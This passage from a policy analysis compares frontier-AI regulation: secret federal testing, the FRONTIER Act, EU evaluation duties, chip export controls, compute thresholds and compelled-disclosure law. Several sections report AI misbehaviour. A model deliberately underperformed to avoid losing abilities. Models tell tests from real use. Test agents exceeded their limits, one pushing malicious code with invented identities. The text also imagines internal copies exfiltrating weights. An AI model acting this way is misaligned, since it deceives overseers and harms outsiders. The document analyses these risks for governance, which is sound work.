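On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was unclassified but still not public, and that its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Any other developer would have to ask officials which models the government wanted to see. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice.

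Keeping test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published ones, but hiding the procedure is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider would catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work and which do not depend on developers for funding. This looks like a sensible compromise because cleared outsiders can check a secret test without revealing it, though their review would take up some of the 30 days.

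### The FRONTIER Act and Cantwell's framework

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a U.S. House bill that would impose binding duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and it went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Companies in the bill's middle tier would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. A company with a weak framework could easily pass that audit, so the largest developers would also need an evaluator, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. The evaluator could demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. It would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the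 findings first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan.

The bill's standard for adequacy, whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is vague. Testers can measure how often a model completes an attack, but not how many lives its medical research might save. Each evaluator would also propose its own benchmarks when applying for a license, so two evaluators could judge similar models differently.

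The power to order corrections is limited. A company that failed to respond to recommendations could face fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill contains no express penalty for declining to follow them. The department might add one, since the bill directs it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The bill also does not require an assessment between the end of training and release, so a company could release a new model months before its next report. However, an evaluator who decided that new abilities had undermined an earlier finding would have to report this within seven days.

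The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the withdrawal powers discussed earlier, these orders would expire. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model on those grounds, though they could argue that an export order rested on some other concern.

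The department would have 180 days to write the rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first evaluator got its license, so the first compulsory assessments might come 18 months or more after the bill became law.

The July bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say the revision drops that bar but still lacks binding federal safety standards.

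Such standards are the core of the plan that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released on October 7. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested dividing the work by expertise, with national-security staff testing for biological and nuclear weapons and private firms testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape. Continuous testing suits models that change often better than a single test. But the plan has no legislative text and does not specify how it would be enforced, so it is hard to compare with the House bill on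 the point that matters most to developers.

### The European evaluation duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way of complying. Signatories test for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must try to match the effort a real attacker would put into drawing out a model's abilities, and must guard against the model hiding them. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the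 model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They report the results to the European Commission's AI Office.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. If the results are bad, it can request fixes under Article 93 and fine a company that refuses. Of the regimes compared here, the European one comes closest to a complete testing duty already in force, though the developer still does most of the testing.

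| Regime | What triggers testing | Who tests | Risks covered | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer volunteers a model before releasing it to trusted partners | Federal agencies | Cyberattacks | No stated consequence |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Size of the company | Licensed private evaluators | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous serious crime, loss of control | Company must respond; suspension if the risk is imminent |
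| Cantwell's framework | Coverage by NIST standards | Government and private testers | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Undecided |
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk and a place on the EU market | Developer, normally with outside evaluators; the Commission if needed | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Commission can request fixes and impose fines |

### The Zero Energy test

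On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that specialists spent five months building the range with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and expected it to remain unbeaten for some time. Most ranges contain an attack route that the designers planted. Zero Energy's designers planted none and hardened the network, so a model had to find weaknesses they had missed.

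GPT-6.2 Astra got through the test without human help in all 12 of its runs, as did GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168. The National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

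The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but the testers had turned off the cyber safeguards, so it is little evidence of what a customer could do with them. Nobody was defending the network either, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real security team might have noticed an intruder within five hours. Still, 23 successes in 23 completed runs are hard to explain by luck, and the cost would not deter even a small criminal group that obtained a version without safeguards.

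Another evaluator's results look less dramatic. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular describes testing the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Both evaluators found a large jump between the two models. They would probably disagree about how close GPT-6 Astra is to the limit of human skill, so a regulator that relied on only one of them would get a partial picture.

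### What weakens a test

A model that completes an attack has shown that it has the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. The AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, and it had not finished a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. The institute reported that a newer version later completed both of the ranges it was then using, so a law that treated the earlier result as proof of safety would have been wrong within one update.

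A model may also do worse on a test on purpose. In a 2024 experiment by the safety group Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that high scores would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model could pass every safety test by behaving well only when it detects one. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or retrain a copy of the model to do its best and check whether its score rises sharply. Neither method is certain to work, and companies may refuse the access needed for retraining unless the law gives evaluators a right to it.

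Short deadlines also make testing harder. If a hard range takes five months to build, officials with 30 days can only use tests they already have. Once a model has solved a range in every run, that range can't show how much better the next model is, so the builders have to build a harder one.

Evaluators may also hold back criticism for fear of losing business. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a company and its auditor to have a financial stake in each other and would ban fees that depend on the result. But only about five companies would need a licensed evaluator, so evaluators would still have a strong reason not to offend any of them. Letting the government assign evaluators, and pay them from a levy on developers, would reduce that pressure.

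Tests can themselves do harm. In another exercise, the AI Security Institute compared two ranges using seven models and 122 runs. The models exceeded the task's permitted limits 19 times, in 10 of the runs, according to DataCentreNews UK. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the Hugging Face attack by seeking containment rules in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). His idea seems right, because a law that requires people to provoke dangerous behavior should also require them to isolate the model first.

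### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, sets thousands of copies to work on its own software in February, and plans to release the model to trusted partners in June. Under Executive Order 14409, officials might not examine the model until May. By then the copies will have spent three months inside the company, perhaps with access to the servers that hold the model's weights and the systems that monitor them. They could already have copied the weights elsewhere or left flaws in the code for the next model. If the company cancels the release, the review may never happen.

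Tying required tests to a model's release made more sense when companies earned money from a model only by selling it. They can now profit from using it in their own research, and strict tests at release give a developer one more reason to keep a capable model to itself.

The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap. It requires a public report on a model only when outsiders get to use it, but the licensed evaluators would also examine internal use, and the secretary's emergency orders could cover it. The EU's rules are weaker here. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that have not yet reached the market. The Code asks signatories to run lighter evaluations during development, which helps with models headed for release but probably not with a research model that the company never means to sell.

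A better trigger for testing would be when a model can first act on the company's own systems. Developers make many experimental versions, so fully examining each one would be wasteful. Quick automated tests could screen them all, and outside evaluators could focus on those that score high or that the company wants to use widely.

### Three testing rules under the First Amendment

Suppose Congress required developers to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations against a simulated network ten times, on isolated machines, before putting it to use. This rule regulates conduct. It orders a company to carry out an experiment, much as a safety agency might order a carmaker to crash-test a car, and it applies whatever the model says. A developer could argue that the rule delays speech, but a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and a short delay to prevent serious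 attacks should pass. If the developer had to wait for an official to approve the results, the rules on licensing would also apply.

If the company must also send the Commerce Department its success rate, its transcripts and a signed account of its methods within ten days, the law is compelling speech. That requirement should be fairly easy to defend, because the company would be reporting facts about its own product to a regulator, not to the public. A duty to certify that the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks would be harder to defend, because that is an opinion with which companies may sincerely disagree. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by sending government testers to run the experiment and write the report themselves, since the company would then have to give the testers access but would not have to say anything.

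Suppose a state adds 200 questions about immigration to its safety test and fails any model that criticizes federal policy in more than 5 percent of its answers. This content rule discriminates by viewpoint, and courts would almost certainly strike it down for the same reasons they would strike down a ban on criticizing the government.

A pass mark for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the European Code, would be a harder case in the United States. Testers could count how often a model lies to get a password out of an employee, which looks like measuring fraud. If they instead measured how far the model shifts people's views on a public question, the pass mark would penalize persuasion, and someone would have to decide which changes of mind were harmful. A challenger could point to a published test that did this. If the benchmark were classified, a company might not know it included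 such questions, so a judge would need to see them under seal.

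## Controls on chips, data centres and training compute

Controls on computing power ("compute") can apply while a developer is still buying or renting chips, months before there is a model to test. They are also among the few measures that could affect an open-weight model before its developer publishes it.

### Why compute is easier to control than software

The standard argument for governing compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute depends on physical machines, and the paper identifies four properties that make it governable.

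The computing power used to train advanced AI is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. It is also excludable, because sellers can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and multiply by their rated speed. A few firms dominate the supply chain, so rules on a handful of companies affect almost every developer. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI.

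A government could use these properties to see who is building large models, to steer compute toward projects it favors, or to enforce a ban on reckless training. The paper reports disagreement among its authors about which of these uses are desirable. It warns of threats to privacy, leaks of trade secrets and a dangerous concentration of power, and recommends leaving small-scale computing alone. It also acknowledges that a rule on large clusters would miss narrow models that use little compute to train but could still be dangerous.

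### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Under the rules, exporters score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. They also check who the buyer is and apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license if the rules require one.

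Companies can avoid the controls lawfully by designing a chip just inside the limits. Nvidia did this with the H800, which had slower connections to other chips, until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Smugglers instead have a buyer in a third country order servers and ship them to China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). His prepared statement denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in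 2025, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range makes it hard to tell whether enforcement is improving.

Congress is now close to writing some of the controls into law. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Three measures in the bill concern chips, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described their terms shortly before the text came out:

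- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened the part on repairs, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

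The Commerce Department reviews case by case sales of the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell. The bill would take decisions on Blackwell sales away from the department for a year and a half. Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from last year's defense bill, but Nvidia now says it trusts Congress to set limits.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

A Chinese developer that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, cites reports of Chinese developers renting chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The remedy is a customer check like the ones banks perform, in which the company renting out the chips finds out who the customer is, who owns it and how much compute it uses. The company can do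 this without reading the customer's data.

A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 makes such checks necessary for many data centers abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to each data center, or to several that operate as one. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

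About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips add up to twelve million TPP. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on the H800, which has about the same TPP as the H100. A company renting 760 such chips could repeat that training in about five months without triggering the rule. It could go faster by renting from several unconnected data centers, since the limit does not combine a customer's use across operators. It could also hide its Chinese parent behind a shell company. Under export law, being aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, so a data center or chip seller could not safely ignore obvious signs of a Chinese parent, but a well-made shell company might show none.

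The checks also burden honest customers. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American computer company with a hub in Malaysia, supports stronger safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region." His customers had already passed background checks and now face more.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen that happen before. Nvidia promised to follow the rule but urged Congress to authorize it by statute, and the defense bill would require the Commerce Department to control remote access. A court would find it easier to uphold the rule if a statute authorized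 it.

American cloud companies face no comparable general duty to check their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that they verify foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks, but it did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. Such checks could also help with catastrophic risks that do not involve China. A gang that stole a model's weights would still need somewhere to run them, and a provider that checked its customers might notice a newly formed company renting hundreds of chips.

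### Checking where a chip is

Location verification tests whether a chip is where its paperwork says it should be. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses server data and signal travel times to locate chips.

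The timing method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away by optical fiber. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a chip in Shanghai reply fast enough to seem to be in Singapore. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret signing key and put a copy near the server.

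Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that the location reported by Nvidia's software is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, which matters most for detecting smuggling. Coverage is a bigger weakness. The software monitors a little over 100,000 chips, Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement, and a smuggler has every reason to disconnect a chip from the software. An inspection would have to follow whenever a chip stopped reporting. Nvidia does visit some customers after delivery, but it has an interest in not finding that its own chips were diverted, so the government should be able to check the results. A location check also can't show who is renting the chip.

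Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger measures built into the hardware. A chip could limit how many others it connects to, making large clusters hard to assemble. It could stop working unless an authority renewed its permission, or it could require several parties to approve a risky training run before it started. Sastry and colleagues thought some of these ideas still needed fundamental research. Such measures would also create a new danger, since anyone who stole the authority's keys might be able to shut down thousands of data centers.

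### Have chip controls slowed China?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of controls failed to open a lasting gap, and may have helped Chinese companies by forcing them to build cheaper and more self-sufficient systems. Raschka estimates that the best open model is about three months behind the best closed ones, which fits their claim that no lasting gap opened.

But a small gap does not show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how small it would have been without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. People also do not usually risk smuggling something they can easily replace. Distillation may hide some of the effect, because a laboratory that trains on an American model's answers gets some of the benefit of the compute used to train that model. And benchmarks compare countries'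 best models, whereas a chip shortage might first limit how many copies of a model companies can run.

After the US government approved limited H200 sales, the Chinese government discouraged its laboratories from buying the chips to create demand for Chinese ones, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. This is a reason to expect less from another ban on the H200, though a ban on Blackwell chips might still matter because Chinese companies have less to replace them with. From the evidence, the controls seem to have made Chinese AI more expensive but not kept it far behind.

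Even a successful export ban would leave American companies free to buy all the chips they can afford. The models that attacked Hugging Face came from one of those companies. To learn of similar projects in the United States, the government would need developers to report what they are training.

### Reporting large training runs

A reporting rule requires a developer to tell the government about a training run above a set size. Under the European Union's rule, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses a 10^26 threshold to determine which developers have disclosure duties, but passing the threshold does not itself require a developer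 to give notice that training has begun.

The size of a run follows closely from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, which this calculation treats as the same thing as its weights. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens therefore needs

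6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be 20 percent above California's threshold and 12 times the European one. On 20,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, it would take about six months and draw nearly 30 megawatts, as much as some 20,000 American homes. A regulator could check a developer's report against its power use, chip purchases or cloud bills. Lying about a run of that size would therefore be risky, so a developer who wants to avoid the rule will more likely try to stay below the threshold.

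More efficient training methods make it easier to stay below a compute threshold. If a new method is three times as efficient, a developer can match a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations using only 4 × 10^25, for instance by training a model with 230 billion parameters on 29 trillion tokens. The new model is as dangerous as the old one but falls well below the California threshold, while remaining above the European one.

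| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | California, 10^26 | EU, 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Same ability, three times the efficiency | 230 billion | 29 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Smaller model trained by distillation | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below, unless the larger model wrote most of the text |

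DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula uses the smaller number. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as leading closed models of late 2024.

In April 2025, Ball estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving by around 400 percent a year. At that rate, a threefold gain takes eight to ten months, depending on whether 400 percent means four or five times as efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a threefold gain would take about 13 months. Both estimates predate the models of 2026. At either rate, a fixed threshold would stop covering models of a given ability within a year or so. It would still cover the most capable new models if their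 developers used the efficiency gains to make them better, as they usually have.

Reasoning at run time weakens the threshold in another way. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. With 400 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10^14 operations, and one that involves 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. This extra computation can make the model much better at hard problems, but none of it counts as training. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model of this kind, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by counting later training, such as the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but it does not count the compute that customers use afterwards. Customer checks by cloud providers are more useful here, since anyone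 who needs a lot of compute to run a model must own or rent it.

Distillation is harder to deal with. The smaller model in the table uses a twentieth of the original's training compute but may have much of its ability. California's definition does not count compute that another company used to train the original. Under the recitals to the European AI Act, compute used to generate synthetic training data does count. If the original model generated all 10 trillion tokens of the smaller model's training data, that would add 8 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.4 × 10^25, above the European threshold. But a developer that bought a few million well-chosen answers would add almost no compute to its total.

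Lawmakers can lower a threshold, though this brings in more harmless models from smaller companies. They can also update it. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which addressed one kind of narrow but dangerous model. These adjustments make compute a reasonably good way to decide which developers an agency should look at first, though it still doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

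### When a limit on hardware burdens speech

Neither chips nor their sale is speech. An American company that wants to sell Blackwell chips in China would have almost no First Amendment claim, and its foreign customers abroad would have none. A limit on compute inside the United States is a harder case, because people there use chips to write, publish and run models that answer questions. Two Supreme Court decisions set the boundaries.

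*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) concerned a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publishers used, which exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. Only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and the *Star*'s owner paid about two-thirds of the total. Ink, like chips, isn't speech, and the Court found no sign that legislators had meant to punish anyone. It still struck down the tax, because the tax singled out the press and fell on only a few publishers. A state that can tax a handful of newspapers can threaten them with a higher tax to influence what they print.

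Three years later, the Court limited that decision in *Arcara*, the bookstore case. It said that a law aimed at conduct raises a First Amendment question if the conduct is itself expressive or if the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression.

If Congress capped the size of every computing cluster, whether used for weather forecasts, drug research or chatbots, the case would look like *Arcara*, and a court might not apply the First Amendment at all. A cap only on clusters that train language models, or only on companies that offer chatbots to the public, would look more like the ink tax. Rules on frontier AI are vulnerable to that comparison because they usually affect so few developers, perhaps fewer than the 11 publishers that paid Minnesota's tax.

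The government would answer that it chose those developers because of the danger. *Turner* supports this, since the Court accepted that a law may treat one medium differently because of its special characteristics. Courts would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and a cap tied to evidence about weapons or cyberattacks could pass. A developer would have a stronger case if it could show that the threshold made little sense, for instance because the cap didn't cover an equally capable model trained with less compute.

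Giving officials discretion would create a more serious problem. If an official could decide which laboratories deserve compute, as some of the steering proposals in Sastry and colleagues' paper would allow, the reasoning in *Lakewood* would apply even though the permits were for machines. Customer checks are safe as long as the provider looks only at identity and chip-hours. If the law made the provider read what customers wrote and cut off those who wrote on certain subjects, the check would become a content rule.

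### State rights to compute

Some states want to protect computing more strongly than the First Amendment does. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law, SB 212, in April 2025. It applies when state or local government restricts people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes in a way that infringes their rights to property and free expression. The government must show that the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills, and some in New Hampshire proposed putting the right in the state constitution.

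The standard in Montana's SB 212 is close to strict scrutiny, and a challenger may not have to prove first that computing is speech. This would matter most for a rule like the general cap on clusters. Under *Arcara*, the state might not have to justify the cap under the First Amendment at all, but SB 212 could require it to show that no narrower rule would work. SB 212 probably would not affect a duty to publish a safety framework, because that duty does not restrict anyone's use of a computer. It also would not protect someone who used rented chips for a cyberattack, because that purpose is not lawful. SB 212 lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and stopping nuisances caused by data centers.

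Montana's law does not limit Congress or BIS, because a state cannot restrict the federal government. Montana's legislature could also exempt a later AI law from it by an ordinary vote, which it could not do if the right were in the state constitution. Without such an exemption, Montana would struggle to defend a licensing rule based on training compute alone. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest, but a challenger could point out that a threshold of 10^26 operations covers some harmless models and misses a distilled model that is nearly as capable as the original.

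## Public safety disclosures and compelled speech

A disclosure law lets a company buy chips and train models as it likes, but requires it to tell the public something about the dangers. This duty is central to the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Disclosure costs companies far less than a license or a cap on computing power would, which probably helps explain why it became law first. But the First Amendment gives companies a limited right not to speak. In November 2026, a federal appeals court relied on that right to block most of California's climate-risk disclosure rules, and its reasoning is directly relevant to parts of the AI laws.

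### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on March 27 brought the act close to California's law and cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It closely follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly outside audit, the first such audit that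 an American law has required of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Each law requires two public documents. The first is the safety framework, which only large developers have to write. The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.

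The second document is a report that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. In California, the report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A company can put all this in the system card it would normally publish with a model.

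| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Exempt | No general exemption | Accredited universities doing academic research | No general exemption |
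| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Model report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, published with redactions |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
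| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A company must describe what it redacts and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Private citizens cannot sue to enforce these duties in any of the three states, though SB 53 lets employees who work on safety sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting dangers. New York and Illinois also fine a large developer $1,000 a day if it operates without registering.

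The maximum fine under SB 53 is small, at 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that never publishes a model report breaks the law but can't be fined under it. California might still be able to sue a smaller company under its general law against unfair business practices. The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap in its penalties.

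### The tests for compelled speech

When a law makes someone say a particular thing, courts usually treat it as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. They are more lenient with commercial speech, which in its narrowest sense means speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. Without more lenient treatment for disclosure rules, the government could hardly require an ingredients list.

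The usual test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York regulators had banned an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it, but struck the ban down because it also covered advertisements for energy-saving products. A law therefore fails the test if it restricts more speech than the interest requires.

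*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an easier test for some compelled disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Court sided with the state on that point. It held that a company has little interest in withholding purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services, so the government may require disclosure if the requirement is reasonably related to a proper aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

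Most disclosure laws survive the lenient *Zauderer* test, so companies challenging them argue that it doesn't apply. The Supreme Court's 5–4 decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA) in 2018 strengthened that argument. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." Companies can now argue that even a factual disclosure is too controversial for *Zauderer*.

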